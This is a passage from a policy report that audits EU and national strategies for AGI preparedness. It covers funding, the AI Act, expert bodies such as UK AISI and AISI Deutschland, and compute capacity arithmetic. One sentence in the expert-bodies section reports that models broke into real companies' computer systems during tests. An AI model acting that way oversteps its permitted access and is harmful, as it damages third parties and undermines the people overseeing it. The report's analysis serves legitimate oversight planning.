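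Most of Apply AI concerns adoption. Only 13.5 per cent of EU businesses used AI, and the Commission proposed measures in eleven sectors, such as screening centres for cancer and heart disease, self-driving vehicle services in cities and a platform for farming software. It is funding them with around €1bn from existing programmes, including Horizon Europe, the EU's research fund. That is a reasonable sum for pilot projects and shared tools, and the Commission expects it to attract more money, but firms would still have to pay for most adoption across the economy themselves. If the €1bn were split equally, which the Commission does not plan, each sector would get about €90m. For European manufacturing, with its 2.2 million enterprises, that is about €40 per enterprise. The Commission has at least acted promptly. It had already earmarked €1bn in funding calls by the Action Plan's first anniversary,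 according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Continent Action Plan delivers major milestones*.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technological sovereignty, explained in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen on the Apply AI Strategy* that the Commission set up the Apply AI Alliance to coordinate the work. The Alliance is an open forum whose participants include companies, consultancies, universities, civil society groups and individual citizens. The Commission stresses that the strategy is not top-down. A forum is a sensible way to learn why farmers distrust AI tools, but it would be little use in a crisis, when somebody has to give instructions.

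The text of Apply AI is easy to change. The Commission plans to update it continuously and may add sectors such as finance and tourism. Redirecting the money would take longer because each funding programme has its own rules and purposes.

Negele and colleagues judged that the EU's AI strategies were growing more ambitious but did not yet match the pace and scale of global competition. They also found that the strategies were not as integrated as AGI would require. They stopped collecting material a month after Apply AI came out.

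### How much of InvestAI is public money?

Von der Leyen launched InvestAI at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. It is meant to "mobilise" €200bn of investment in AI, according to CoinGeek's *EU unveils dual strategies to drive AI growth across Europe*. Governments use "mobilise" both for money they spend and for money they hope others will spend, so it is unclear from the headline figure how much is public.

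Only €20bn of the €200bn total has a clear purpose. A Commission notice in Cyprus News Agency's *Daily News* describes it as a facility to support up to five AI gigafactories. The notice also raises the possibility of co-financing by the European Investment Bank, the EU's public lender, so some of the money may be loans rather than grants. The other €180bn remains an aspiration until its sources are identified.

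Groups in 16 member states have submitted expressions of interest in gigafactories worth more than €230bn, but these do not commit anyone to building anything. The Commission had planned its formal call for early 2026, and at the end of November von der Leyen was still insisting that there could be no more delays.

The Commission wants private investors to close most of the gap. In TRT Haber's *AB hızla sanayide yapay zekayı kullanmayı planlıyor*, von der Leyen says the whole technology sector, from rare earths and energy to chips and AI applications, needs about €500bn in investment, and that most of it should be private. Virkkunen made the same point in June, in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen and Commissioner Jørgensen*, when she announced talks on a European fund that would buy stakes in technology companies. The Commission proposed such a fund, the Sovereign Tech Equity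 Fund, in late November as part of its Quantum Act, but the fund has not yet been adopted.

Private investors can build a lot of computing capacity, but they have little reason to keep some of it free for emergencies. A data centre's owner earns most when customers use every chip, whereas a government preparing for a supplier's withdrawal wants some chips available at short notice. If the EU wants such a reserve, it will have to pay for it or make it a condition of public support. The best time to set that condition is before the Commission signs the gigafactory contracts.

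### The AI Act as a planning tool

The AI Act is the only item in this audit that legally binds AI developers. Its obligations for general-purpose models already applied when the Commission published Apply AI. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has also had the power to supervise and penalise providers of these models, according to the Italian online magazine Agenda Digitale (2026).

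The power to demand information from developers matters most to planners, but it may not cover models that a company keeps for its own researchers, because the Act regulates models placed on the EU market. Those internal models could be the most important ones. An auditor should also check how often the AI Office has used its powers to demand documents, test models or impose fines.

Agenda Digitale points out that the AI Office, which enforces these rules, also collects expert advice on how to strengthen European AI. Combining the two tasks saves scarce expertise but creates a conflict of interest. The office could be tempted to treat a European developer leniently because the Commission wants it to succeed, and American developers could portray a justified fine as industrial policy. A plan that relies on the AI Office for impartial warnings should separate the people who assess models from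 those who promote European ones.

National authorities are responsible for other parts of the Act. In October 2025 the European Commission noted that a significant number of member states had not yet set theirs up.

Changing the Act takes time, even when the aim is to reduce the burden on companies. In November 2025 the Commission proposed an "AI Omnibus" to simplify the rules and cut compliance costs. The changes, which included later deadlines for high-risk systems, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Eight months is fast for EU legislation, but if the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, as Kokotajlo and colleagues estimated, it quadruples in that time. New duties for developers would probably meet more resistance than later deadlines did. A preparedness plan should therefore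 rely on existing powers, or ask Parliament to approve emergency powers well before anyone needs them.

### What the Expert Forum recommended

The European Commission's report of 15 July 2026 presents the views of more than 100 experts who met in April at the first session of the AI Office's Expert Forum on Frontier AI. They included about 50 technical researchers, 40 people from business and investment, and 20 from think tanks and academia. Nine European AI developers, including Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs, took part, as did large non-European developers. The report is not binding on the member states or the Commission.

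The experts went further on AGI than the Commission had in its own strategies. Agenda Digitale reports their view that frontier AI could match or exceed human performance in all cognitive tasks within a decade or sooner, although they stressed the uncertainty. They observed that leading developers increasingly use their best models to automate research on the next ones. Several saw this as a step towards recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI builds its own successor without human help. Companies also use their strongest models internally before releasing them, so governments don't fully know what AI can already do. The experts thought AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks was improving especially fast. One model had recently found a 27-year-old flaw in a security-hardened operating system used in critical infrastructure.

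The experts also described how far Europe lags commercially. In the spring of 2026 the two leading AI companies, neither of them European, reported combined annualised revenues of about $60bn. Revenue at the faster-growing of the two had increased more than fifteenfold in little over a year. Europe's frontier developers together earned about 1 per cent as much as their foreign competitors, and European AI companies attracted around 6 per cent of the world's venture funding for AI. The experts cautioned that the leading companies were still making large losses, and that nobody had yet shown that frontier AI can be a lasting business.

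Their recommendations mostly concern four obstacles to private investment in Europe:

- **Computing power and energy.** In 2025 industrial electricity cost on average more than twice as much in the EU as in the United States, and about 50 per cent more than in China. The experts proposed special zones for data centres, where developers would apply to a single office for permits and could reuse the grid connections of closed coal plants. They also wanted the EU's share of the world's computing power to match its share of the world economy.
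- **Capital for growing companies.** This was the tightest financial constraint. The experts suggested an AI growth facility modelled on national sovereign wealth funds, with support from the European Investment Bank.
- **Training data.** Developers are unsure how copyright and data protection law apply to training, and in particular whether a model could itself count as personal data. Proposals included an exemption for training under data protection law, wider copyright exceptions, and payments to rights holders based on what models produce.
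- **Talent.** Europe trains many AI researchers but struggles to keep them. The experts proposed a digital technology visa that holders could take from one member state to another.

Several of these measures would directly benefit developers and investors, but they could still be justified. The figures on electricity prices, for example, support the case for data centre zones. The proposals on training data deserve closer scrutiny because they would shift rights from authors and internet users to developers. A forum with more writers and privacy regulators might have balanced these interests differently.

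The experts cautioned that the one to two years after their meeting, a period ending between April 2027 and April 2028, could be decisive. This timeframe is a judgement about how quickly Europe's position might worsen, not a calculation. It is plausible for power plants and data centres, which take years to build, but less so for work such as drafting crisis procedures, which would still be worth doing in 2029.

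On coordination, the experts told the European Commission that frontier AI had to become a political priority, with the staff and structures to act on it within and across institutions. The AI Office has promised to rank their recommendations by priority and work with others to carry them out. It can prepare decisions this way but has no authority over national energy regulators or finance ministries.

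### The Snabe blueprint

The newest document, *Europe's Industrial AI Opportunity*, is the work of one adviser, Jim Hagemann Snabe, who chairs the supervisory board of the German engineering group Siemens. The Commission appointed him special envoy for industrial AI on 3 June 2026, and he delivered the document on 30 November. It is the industrial blueprint that the Commission brought forward from March 2027.

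CDE Almería's *La presidenta von der Leyen recibe el plan maestro* (2026), which carries the Commission's announcement in Spanish, lists six priority sectors: health, transport, agriculture and food, defence and space, advanced manufacturing, and robotics. Each sector has one initiative, and the other four initiatives cover technology that all sectors need: AI models, governance, computing power and semiconductors. To speed things up, Snabe recommends simpler rules, more data sharing, certification of AI models and targeted funding.

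Some of his goals for 2030 are easier to check than others. ABC Color's *Von der Leyen recibe una hoja de ruta para impulsar la IA* (2026) reports that he wants 7 per cent of Europeans to use driverless vehicles by then, which a survey could confirm. He also wants every member state's armed forces to be "AI-native", but almost any army that buys enough software could claim that. All the goals concern the use and supply of industrial AI, and none describes how Europe should cope with AGI.

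Two of his proposals would nevertheless fit well in a preparedness plan. One is a governance layer, software and rules that let a company control the AI models and agents it uses and replace parts of the system without depending on one supplier. This would make it easier to switch if a supplier withdrew. The other is to introduce retraining, safety nets and changes to tax and welfare before automation has widespread effects. Key4biz's *AI industriale, presentato il piano di Snabe per l’Europa* reports that about 80 per cent of the people who will be working in 2030 already have jobs, so Europe cannot rely on schools and universities to prepare the workforce.

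Snabe gives Europe 12 to 18 months to speed up its adoption of AI. To show how far behind it is, he cites the number of notable models developed in the previous year: 59 in the United States, 35 in China and two in Europe, including the UK. These figures are better evidence about building models than about using them, and he mainly argues that Europe's advantage lies in use. He also has a professional interest in that argument because he chairs Siemens, which sells factory automation. He may well be right, but the Commission should test his priorities against those of people with less at stake.

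A public consultation on the blueprint runs until 22 January 2027, according to Fakti.bg, and the Commission will take stock in March. Key4biz reports that Snabe's full report is still due that month. But the Commission's announcement says the planned report became the blueprint and mentions only a review, so a second, longer document may not follow.

Von der Leyen's statements leave the EU's overall goal unclear. In September she said that Europe need not develop frontier technology itself, which Soares and Jahangir call a major shift from 2025, when the stated view was that European AI was essential to the continent's independence. At the presentation of the blueprint in November, she said that Europe must be able to create tomorrow's frontier technologies, according to Teleborsa's *Von der Leyen riceve il blueprint sull'AI industriale* (2026). The statements are compatible if Europe wants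 to build some frontier technology and buy the rest. But a budget official would need to know which technologies to build and which to buy, and she did not specify this in either speech.

### What is missing

| Document | Goal for AGI | Money and goal | Coordinator | Speed of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Continent Action Plan | Expects AGI; the goal is AI leadership | Too broad a goal to judge | Commission | Text fast, infrastructure slow |
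| Apply AI | Defines AGI; the goal is adoption and European frontier models | About €1bn, enough for pilots | Apply AI Alliance, a forum | Text fast, funding slower |
| InvestAI | None; the goal is more investment | €200bn promised, €20bn with a defined use | Commission, with the European Investment Bank | Slow once building starts |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | None; sets duties for developers | Not a spending programme | AI Office | Eight months for the 2026 changes |
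| Expert Forum report | Expects AI to match people, perhaps within a decade; urges targets for 2030 | No budget of its own | AI Office ranks the proposals | Fast, but only advice |
| Snabe blueprint | None; ten goals for industrial AI | No budget of its own | Commission reviews it in March 2027 | Fast, but only advice |

The Commission has written in two strategies that AGI may be approaching, but the accompanying actions are about building AI and using more of it. A preparedness plan would have to add triggers for a response, funds the EU can release at short notice, and an official with authority to act across departments.

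The EU already has several useful measures, but nothing connects them. Suppose the labour market monitoring under Apply AI picked up a sudden fall in the hiring of junior accountants. The AI Office could ask developers whether their newest models were the cause, and a retraining scheme like the one Snabe proposes could start in the regions with the most accounting jobs. For that to happen, someone would have to receive the warning, have the authority to request information from developers and control the retraining budget. At present these tasks fall to different bodies, and the retraining scheme is only a recommendation.

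None of these documents is the AGI Preparedness Report that Negele and colleagues urged von der Leyen to commission. The Expert Forum advises an initiative to develop frontier AI, and Snabe's mandate covered industrial AI, so neither can substitute for it. But Snabe delivered his recommendations less than six months after he started, which shows how quickly the Commission can obtain such a report. At that pace, if von der Leyen ordered an AGI Preparedness Report at the March 2027 review, it would be ready by September.

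## Taking stock of national strategies and expert bodies

National governments control much of what a preparedness plan must cover, including defence and most taxation, so its drafters need to audit national strategies as well. They also need to know who would tell ministers that AI had reached a dangerous or disruptive level. Most European governments have an AI strategy, but few have an expert body that can test frontier models, and Germany's opened only in August 2026.

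### What the national strategies cover

By December 2024, 24 of the EU's 27 member states had adopted a national AI strategy, according to the OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*. Croatia, Greece and Slovakia were still writing theirs. Even if all three have since finished, the count would be weak evidence of readiness for AGI, because it includes any AI strategy, whatever its purpose. The contents also change quickly, and eight of the 24 governments were already updating their strategies when the OECD wrote its review.

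About half of the member states told the OECD that generative AI, which produces text, images or code, had prompted recent revisions. The 2023 and 2024 updates focus on infrastructure, cooperation with companies, and the opportunities and risks of generative AI. None of the revisions the OECD describes includes a measure for AGI.

Most governments coordinate their AI policy through committees of ministries, and several reported trouble getting the ministries to work together. Austria, Ireland and Italy have put the prime minister's or chancellor's office in charge. This is a better starting point for a preparedness plan because that office is more likely to be able to settle disputes between ministries. Fewer than half of the member states use well-defined indicators to measure whether their AI strategy is working.

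### The United Kingdom, France and Germany

The United Kingdom is outside the OECD's count, but other European governments often treat it as a model. Its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology runs the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and a Sovereign AI Unit, which has up to £500m to strengthen the country's independence in AI. The Foreign Office, the Ministry of Defence and the Cabinet Office also have AI units. Negele and colleagues cite estimates that at least 300 full-time staff in the institute and the department work on strategic awareness and AI policy. The government therefore has much of the knowledge that a plan needs, but it would still have to decide how to act on it.

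France published its AI strategy in 2018 and at first concentrated on research and computing capacity. From 2022 to 2025 the government emphasized adoption more, especially by small and medium-sized companies, and in 2023 it added funding calls for generative AI. The strategy is part of France 2030, a €54bn investment plan for strategic industries, so only part of that sum is for AI. As the OECD describes it, the AI strategy is an industrial strategy. Its most useful feature for preparedness is a National Coordinator for AI who reports to the prime minister.

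Germany's newest document dates from early November 2026. At a digital summit in Berlin, Chancellor Friedrich Merz and Digital Minister Karsten Wildberger presented AI as a source of growth and a remedy for staff shortages in public offices. A task force at Wildberger's ministry has the job of turning Germany into an "AI nation" by 2030. The news site netzpolitik.org reports in *Bund verschleiert KI-Ausgaben* that the task force recorded about 440 AI measures across the ministries. But the task force's own report states that its targets do not justify funding decisions or prejudge any budget.

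Germany's spending on AI is hard to work out, even for members of parliament. Agora Digitale Transformation, a think tank, found just over €800m in the 2026 core budget under headings clearly linked to AI. After its researchers read the detailed notes, just under €400m remained, and €274m of that also paid for other things. Only about €125m was unmistakably for AI. Total AI spending is probably higher than that, because the mixed items include some AI spending and a separate special fund pays for more. The research ministry holds about 72 per cent of the €800m and the digital ministry 14 per cent, so a preparedness plan from the digital ministry would need other ministries' money as well as their consent.

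### Smaller states

Spain has the best routine for checking progress. Officials review the indicators for each project in its 2024 strategy every quarter and report to the Council of Ministers once a year. These indicators only track whether projects deliver, but the government could add a few that track AI capabilities, such as the length of task that the best models can complete. Ministers would already have a fixed date for discussing them.

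Denmark's approach for 2024 to 2027 has its own funding and focuses on ethical AI, competitive companies and AI in public services. A task force brings together central government, all five regions and 98 municipalities. It is meant to shape AI strategy rather than manage emergencies, but a preparedness plan could include the same contacts in case a supplier withdrew a model that local services depended on.

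The Netherlands has moved most of its AI policy into broader digital strategies. In January 2024 it became one of the first member states to publish a government-wide vision for generative AI, with principles such as safety, equity and sustainability. Officials can use these principles to choose between systems, but a hospital manager would need other guidance on what to do when the chosen system stops working.

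Poland announced a dedicated AI fund in November 2024, along with a cross-government council to oversee projects and guide policy. If both work as intended, Poland will have funding and a coordinating body, two of the audit's criteria. Sweden has long had a more decentralised system. It published a digitalisation strategy in May 2025 and announced that a separate AI strategy would follow.

### Four expert bodies

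The British government founded UK AISI in 2023 with £100m and let it depart from normal civil service rules on hiring and pay. The institute recruited a team of leading AI researchers within three months. The government pledged a further £240m in 2025. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) puts UK AISI's funding at £66m a year. At that rate, £240m would last about three and a half years. One of the institute's teams tracks warning signs of AI progress and writes briefings for government decision-makers.

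The EU AI Office began with €46m, less than half of UK AISI's initial funding, although it serves a much larger jurisdiction and also has to enforce the AI Act. Only one of its six units focuses on AI safety. The others work on areas such as robotics, health and innovation policy, so the gap in spending on frontier AI is probably wider than the gap in total funding. These are starting budgets, however, and current budgets might compare differently.

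France assembled its National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of Artificial Intelligence (INESIA) from existing institutes, so it could use staff and facilities it already had without creating a new legal body. The national security secretariat and the economics ministry's enterprise directorate supervise it jointly. Critics cited by Negele and colleagues argue that INESIA lacks the UK AISI's stable budget and freedom of action, and that its member institutes may become rivals or fail to share what they know.

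Germany had only scattered AI units in ministries and agencies when Negele and colleagues finished their study. On 8 June 2026 its National Security Council decided to found AISI Deutschland, an institute that started work in Berlin on 31 August. For now it is virtual and draws on two existing agencies. According to dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start*, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) handles security, meaning protection against attack and misuse. The Federal Network Agency handles safety, meaning unintended errors such as a medical AI overlooking a tumour.

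This division doesn't fit frontier AI well. During tests, models from Anthropic and OpenAI have broken into the computer systems of real companies, which is both an unintended error and a cyberattack. The Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026) reported on 27 October that the government had no concrete plans yet for the institute's long-term organisation, staffing or funding.

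| Body | Form | Money | Pay and hiring | National security work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Part of a ministry | £100m at first; now £66m a year | Wide exemptions from civil service rules | Yes |
| EU AI Office | Part of the Commission | €46m at first | Less flexible than UK AISI | No |
| INESIA | Consortium of existing institutes | Less stable than UK AISI's, according to critics | Less flexible, according to critics | Yes |
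| AISI Deutschland | Virtual, within two agencies | Undecided; proposals of €60m to at least €75m a year | Undecided | Yes |

Not every country needs a body of this size. If all 27 member states spent €75m a year, they would together spend about €2bn a year and compete for the same few specialists. A smaller state could instead pay for a team that can explain what other institutes' findings mean for the country's hospitals, banks and power stations. The country would then depend on what those institutes agreed to share. Pralle and colleagues point out that Germany will be in this position until it has built up its institute.

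### How pay rules limit expertise

An expert body can only find what its staff know how to look for, and the people best able to test frontier models can also work for the companies that build them. Pralle and colleagues cite the payroll company Rise, which reports that pay for AI safety and alignment specialists has risen by 45 per cent since 2023. This is one company's figure rather than an official statistic, but it suggests why ordinary public salaries may not be enough to attract them.

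German law makes the problem worse. The *Besserstellungsverbot* stops organisations that depend on federal money from paying their staff more than comparable federal employees. The digital industry association Bitkom (2026) proposes founding the institute as a limited company owned by the federal government and passing a law to exempt it from the rule. Pralle and colleagues also favour a company, but explain that this legal form would only free the institute from public-sector collective pay agreements. Parliament would still have to exempt it from the *Besserstellungsverbot*.

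Germany already has a precedent in SPRIND, a federally owned company that funds high-risk inventions. A 2023 law lets SPRIND decide for itself to pay staff more when it has compelling reasons. It can also carry over 30 per cent of its annual federal funding into later years. With the same freedom, an AI institute could drop a line of research in October and start another in January without losing the money. A private legal form need not weaken democratic control, because the government, as sole owner, would appoint the director, could issue instructions and would have full rights to information.

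### Mandates and access to models

An institute's mandate determines which dangers it studies. The German council's decision seems to refer mainly to cybersecurity, although the government has announced a broader remit for a second phase. An institute confined to cyberattacks might miss a model that helps people make biological weapons, and would have no reason to warn a labour ministry about threats to bookkeeping jobs. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence want the institute to also cover privacy, ethics and AI at work. But other authorities already deal with much of this, and taking it on would leave a small team less time for frontier models.

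The AI Office and UK AISI have opposite strengths. The AI Office has the legal power to demand information from developers, but no mandate for defence or national security, which remain national responsibilities. The AI Act also defines systemic risk by the effect on the EU market as a whole, so a model that mainly endangered one member state's electricity grid might matter much less under the Act than it would to that state.

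UK AISI has no such enforcement role, but it tested Anthropic's Mythos models and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for security risks before their release, according to The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute*. It relies on developers' cooperation to do this testing. In June 2026, The Decoder found no official confirmation that the EU had secured similar cooperation from either company, though the AI Office's enforcement powers had not yet taken effect. Testing a model before release lets officials discover things nobody has documented yet, whereas a legal power to request documents is useful once they know what to ask for.

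Voluntary access depends on trust, and Pralle and colleagues think Germany's present arrangement could damage it. The Federal Network Agency also helps to enforce the AI Act. A developer that showed an unreleased model to the institute might fear that the agency would ask the Commission to take action based on what it learned. Pralle and colleagues suggest that the institute pass on only general findings to the two agencies and keep information about particular developers to itself. Bitkom also wants a research institute with no regulatory tasks, which would suit any of its members that develop AI.

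Under a strict separation, the institute might find something serious and be unable to tell the authority that could act on it. Tech Policy Press considers what happens after such a discovery more important than the institute's location, for which Berlin, Munich, Saarbrücken and Darmstadt have all had supporters. A preparedness plan could settle what happens next by listing in advance a few findings that the institute must report by name, such as a model that can attack a power grid without human help. Developers would know the list before they agreed to testing, though some might still refuse. Even UK AISI has had trouble getting access before release, according to press reports that Pralle and colleagues cite.

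### Rules in twenty middle powers

A broader comparison shows how unusual the EU's legal powers are. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines the rules for general-purpose AI in 19 countries and the EU. It counts a jurisdiction as a middle power if no company based there has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. France qualifies because outside estimates put the models of its best-known developer, Mistral AI, below that threshold.

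Five researchers worked from official texts rather than summaries or news reports between 8 June and 30 July 2026. They included a document if it defined general-purpose AI, or a type of it such as generative AI, or if it addressed a risk specific to such systems. Loss of human control and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons always counted as such risks. This left 101 documents, including laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills.

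The team then looked for provisions in four areas: assessing risks to society or a whole sector, evaluating models, banning uses or capabilities and monitoring for breaches, and reporting serious incidents. For each provision they recorded details such as who had the duty, when it applied and how binding it was. They recorded a "confirmed absence" in an area only after completing a set list of searches and finding nothing, so readers can tell a country without rules from one that nobody had examined. An outside expert also checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

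| Jurisdiction | Risk assessment | Evaluation | Bans and monitoring | Incident reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | General | General | General | General |
| France, own rules | General | One or more sectors | One or more sectors | None |
| Germany, own rules | None | General | General | None |
| United Kingdom | One or more sectors | General | One or more sectors | One or more sectors |
| Switzerland | None | None | General | None |

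The table gives the scope of the most binding document that Schwab and colleagues found in each area. "General" means that the document applies across the economy. A general document may be only guidance, since only the EU has binding general rules in all four areas. EU law also applies in France and Germany, so their rows show only what they have added. For example, a German company may have to report a serious incident even though Germany has no such rule of its own.

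Across the twenty jurisdictions, only 22 per cent of the provisions are in binding law. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires developers to have their models evaluated. Almost every evaluation body in the sample lacks the power to act on what it finds. Bans on particular uses are nearly four times as common as bans on capabilities. This matters to planners because authorities can check for a dangerous capability before release, but can detect a banned use only when someone attempts it.

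The EU's rules are weaker than the table suggests. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess systemic risks, and a 2025 Code of Practice explains how, listing loss of control among the dangers. But the Code binds only the companies that have signed it. Other developers can demonstrate compliance with the Act by other means, and the EU has not yet adopted a technical standard that defines what is sufficient.

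The study has limits that matter especially for Europe. Its framework draws partly on the AI Act, so the EU was likely to score well. None of the researchers read German fluently, so they relied on AI-assisted translation with expert checks. They also excluded defence and national security, so the study may miss part of what INESIA and the German institute do. Above all, it records what the texts require rather than what officials do, so an institute with a modest legal basis but excellent staff would look weak in the data.

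Anton Leicht, an AI policy analyst whose work Schwab and colleagues discuss, doubts that middle powers can constrain frontier developers at all and thinks these countries should instead regulate how people use AI. The mapping can't show whether he is right, because it doesn't measure the effects of any rule. But a government that accepted his argument would still need to know what the models could do before deciding which uses to restrict.

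### Signs of a weak body

In June 2026 Wildberger said that Germany's institute should quickly test new models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, according to dpa's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute*. In late October the technology site mobiFlip's *Bundesregierung* reported, based on government answers to members of parliament, that the BSI was in contact with Anthropic about Mythos but had run no tests of its own. METR had published a result for an early version of the model in May, so German officials had been able to read about its capabilities for more than five months without testing the model themselves. Because the institute was only two months old by October, the lack of testing reflects Germany's late start more than the quality of its staff.

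Access before release is rare in law as well as in practice. Schwab and colleagues found many provisions that tell a public authority to assess AI risks, about a third of them in the United Kingdom, but none that specifically requires the assessment before a model is released. If an authority waits until release to start work, criminals can get access to the model as soon as it does.

Knowledge can also fail to reach the people who need it. Fewer than a quarter of the risk assessment provisions in the mapping require anyone to send the results to a named authority. The German government plans no separate report on the overall risks of generative AI and refers instead to continuous monitoring and existing European rules. A finance minister can use that monitoring only if someone turns it into a briefing. Pralle and colleagues describe proposals for the German institute to produce regular assessments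 for all departments, but the government has not yet settled the institute's permanent form.

An auditor can look for all of these weaknesses by asking an expert body for three dates for each major model of the past year: when the developer released it, when the body first tested it, and when a minister was first briefed on the results. If the first test came after the release, the body had no early access. If the body never tested a model, its briefings probably rely on press reports and the developer's claims. The contents of a briefing may have to stay secret, but the body could usually give the dates to a parliamentary committee.

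## Working out how much computing capacity is needed

Once ministers know what the newest models can do, they can work out how much computing capacity their country would need to use them. European politicians usually discuss capacity as a share of the world total. Europe has about 5 per cent, and the Snabe blueprint would raise this to 15 per cent by 2030. A share is convenient for comparing regions, but it doesn't show how many chips a hospital or a tax office would use. Planners therefore need to estimate the capacity needed for each use first, and judge the 15 per cent target separately.

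### Measuring Europe's share

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) provides the best-known figures, based on public information about large clusters of AI chips. About 75 per cent of the computing performance in its dataset was in the United States, 14 per cent in China and 5 per cent in Europe. The dataset covers only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputers, so Europe's true share could be different. For example, if Europe had 8 per cent of the capacity missing from the dataset, its true share would be between 7 and 8 per cent, still far behind the United States.

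A 2026 estimate gives Europe almost the same share. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which accompanies a fictional scenario about Europe's decline, puts the world's AI data centre capacity at about 30 gigawatts (GW) at the start of 2026. It assumes that Europe had roughly 5 per cent of this, down from 6 to 7 per cent in early 2025. It also expects Europe to reach around 2 GW by the end of 2026, based on its own database of existing and announced European AI data centres of at least 10 megawatts (MW). These figures suggest that Europe's share is still falling. If world capacity grows 2.2-fold a year, the forecast's current rate, it would reach about 66 GW by the end of 2026, and 2 GW would be only 3 per cent of that. The forecast acknowledges that its database may omit some sites, so 3 per cent could be too low.

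The choice of unit also affects the result. Gigawatts measure how much electricity data centres can draw, not how much computing they do. Chinese chips use more electricity for the same amount of computing, so China has about 11 per cent of world capacity in gigawatts but about 5 per cent in "H100-equivalents", a unit named after a widely used NVIDIA chip. European and American data centres use the same hardware, so the comparison between them holds in either unit.

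Some officials quote much higher figures for Europe because they count every data centre, including those that host websites, email and company databases. *Ressourcenhunger von KI*, published by taz, reports an EU official's estimate that Europe has about a third of the capacity of the United States. This estimate is compatible with Europe having a 5 per cent share of AI computing. These figures also do not show who controls the chips, since an American company's data centre in Norway adds to Europe's share.

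### From uses to chips

To sort uses into the three groups that Negele and colleagues suggest, officials could ask how long a service could stop before people came to serious harm, and what a foreign operator could learn from the data. A ministry might end up with a list like this:

| Control needed | Examples | Capacity to secure |
|---|---|---|
| Full European control | Military planning, intelligence analysis, running the power grid | European-run sites with enough chips for peak demand, and a backup site |
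| Dependence with guarantees | Hospital records, tax assessment, court translation | A supply contract, and reserved chips to run a substitute model |
| Ordinary purchase | Drafting letters, tourist information, most business software | Whatever the market provides |

The Cloud and AI Development Act, which the Commission proposed in June 2026, could give this list a legal form. As Virkkunen and Jørgensen explained, it would let providers show how sovereign their public-sector cloud and AI services are on a four-level scale. The criteria include where the infrastructure is, who controls the software supply chain and how good the cybersecurity is. Suppliers would assess themselves for level 1 but need an outside audit for levels 2 to 4, according to *EU-Rechenzentren* (2026). The strictest requirements would apply to few contracts. In The National's *Making our own choices* (2026), Virkkunen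 describes the critical fields, such as defence, as "not a very big part of our services".

After sorting the uses, officials can estimate how many chips each use needs. For example, an invented country might have 100,000 officials whose work needs full European control. If a fifth of them run an AI agent at the busiest moment of the day, and one chip can serve ten agents, peak demand is 2,000 chips. Keeping 30 per cent of capacity free at the peak raises this to about 2,900, and a complete backup site doubles it to roughly 5,700, or about 6 per cent of one gigafactory.

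Now suppose AI improves so much that every official has ten agents working around the clock. A million agents would need 100,000 chips, a whole gigafactory, even without spare capacity or a backup. The number of officials has not changed, so the increase comes entirely from how they use AI. A plan should therefore state its assumptions about use and revise them every year. It could also tie extra purchases to an observable event, such as agents becoming reliable enough to handle a tax appeal alone.

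### Separating training from inference

Training a large model takes tens of thousands of chips that exchange data constantly, so the chips have to be on one site or on sites with very fast connections. The site needs a large and steady supply of electricity but can be far from users. A developer in Milan could train a model in northern Sweden if power was cheap there. Developers can also save a training run's progress and pause it when the grid is short of electricity.

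Inference is easier than training to spread across many smaller sites. Demand for it rises and falls with the working day, and a hospital can't pause its triage software when the grid is short of power on a cold evening. Distance matters little for office work, since someone in Lisbon would hardly notice that an answer had come from Finland, but it does matter for factory robots and for services that must keep working when international connections fail.

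A planner can estimate training needs by dividing the operations in a training run by the speed of the cluster. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, and a well-run cluster might achieve 40 per cent of that speed in practice. A gigafactory with 100,000 such chips would perform 4 × 10^19 useful operations a second. A training run of 10^26 operations, the upper end of the range for a frontier model given earlier, would take

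10^26 / (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds,

or 29 days. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, however, a frontier run in two years' time will need 25 times as many operations and occupy the same cluster for two years. Faster chips would shorten this, but probably not to a month.

A gigafactory large enough for frontier training when the EU orders it may therefore be too small soon after it opens. It would still be very useful for inference, adapting existing models and training specialised ones. Whether Europe should attempt frontier training is a separate decision, but it has a large effect on how much capacity a plan must include.

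### The 15 per cent target

To meet the blueprint's target, Europe has to triple its share by 2030 while the total is also growing. If world capacity grows by a factor *g* each year for *n* years, Europe's capacity has to grow each year by a factor of

*g* × 3^(1/*n*).

Over four years, 3^(1/4) is about 1.32, so Europe has to grow about a third faster than the world every year.

Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew about 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025. If world capacity grew at that rate for four years, it would increase 39-fold, and Europe's would have to increase 117-fold to triple its share. However, Europe 2031 puts current growth at 2.2-fold a year and forecasts that it will slow to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because a shortage of ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines will limit chip production. Its forecast of 370 GW by 2031 implies average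 growth of about 1.65-fold a year over five years.

| World growth per year | World growth over four years | European growth needed | European growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold, past rate | 39-fold | 117-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 2.2-fold, current rate | 23-fold | 70-fold | 2.9-fold |
| 1.65-fold, average forecast to 2031 | 7-fold | 22-fold | 2.2-fold |

Even in the slowest case, Europe would have to more than double its capacity every year until 2030. Projects that companies and governments have announced would not achieve this. Europe 2031 forecasts that they will give Europe almost 21 GW by 2031, about ten times its capacity at the end of 2026 but only slightly more than 5 per cent of the world total.

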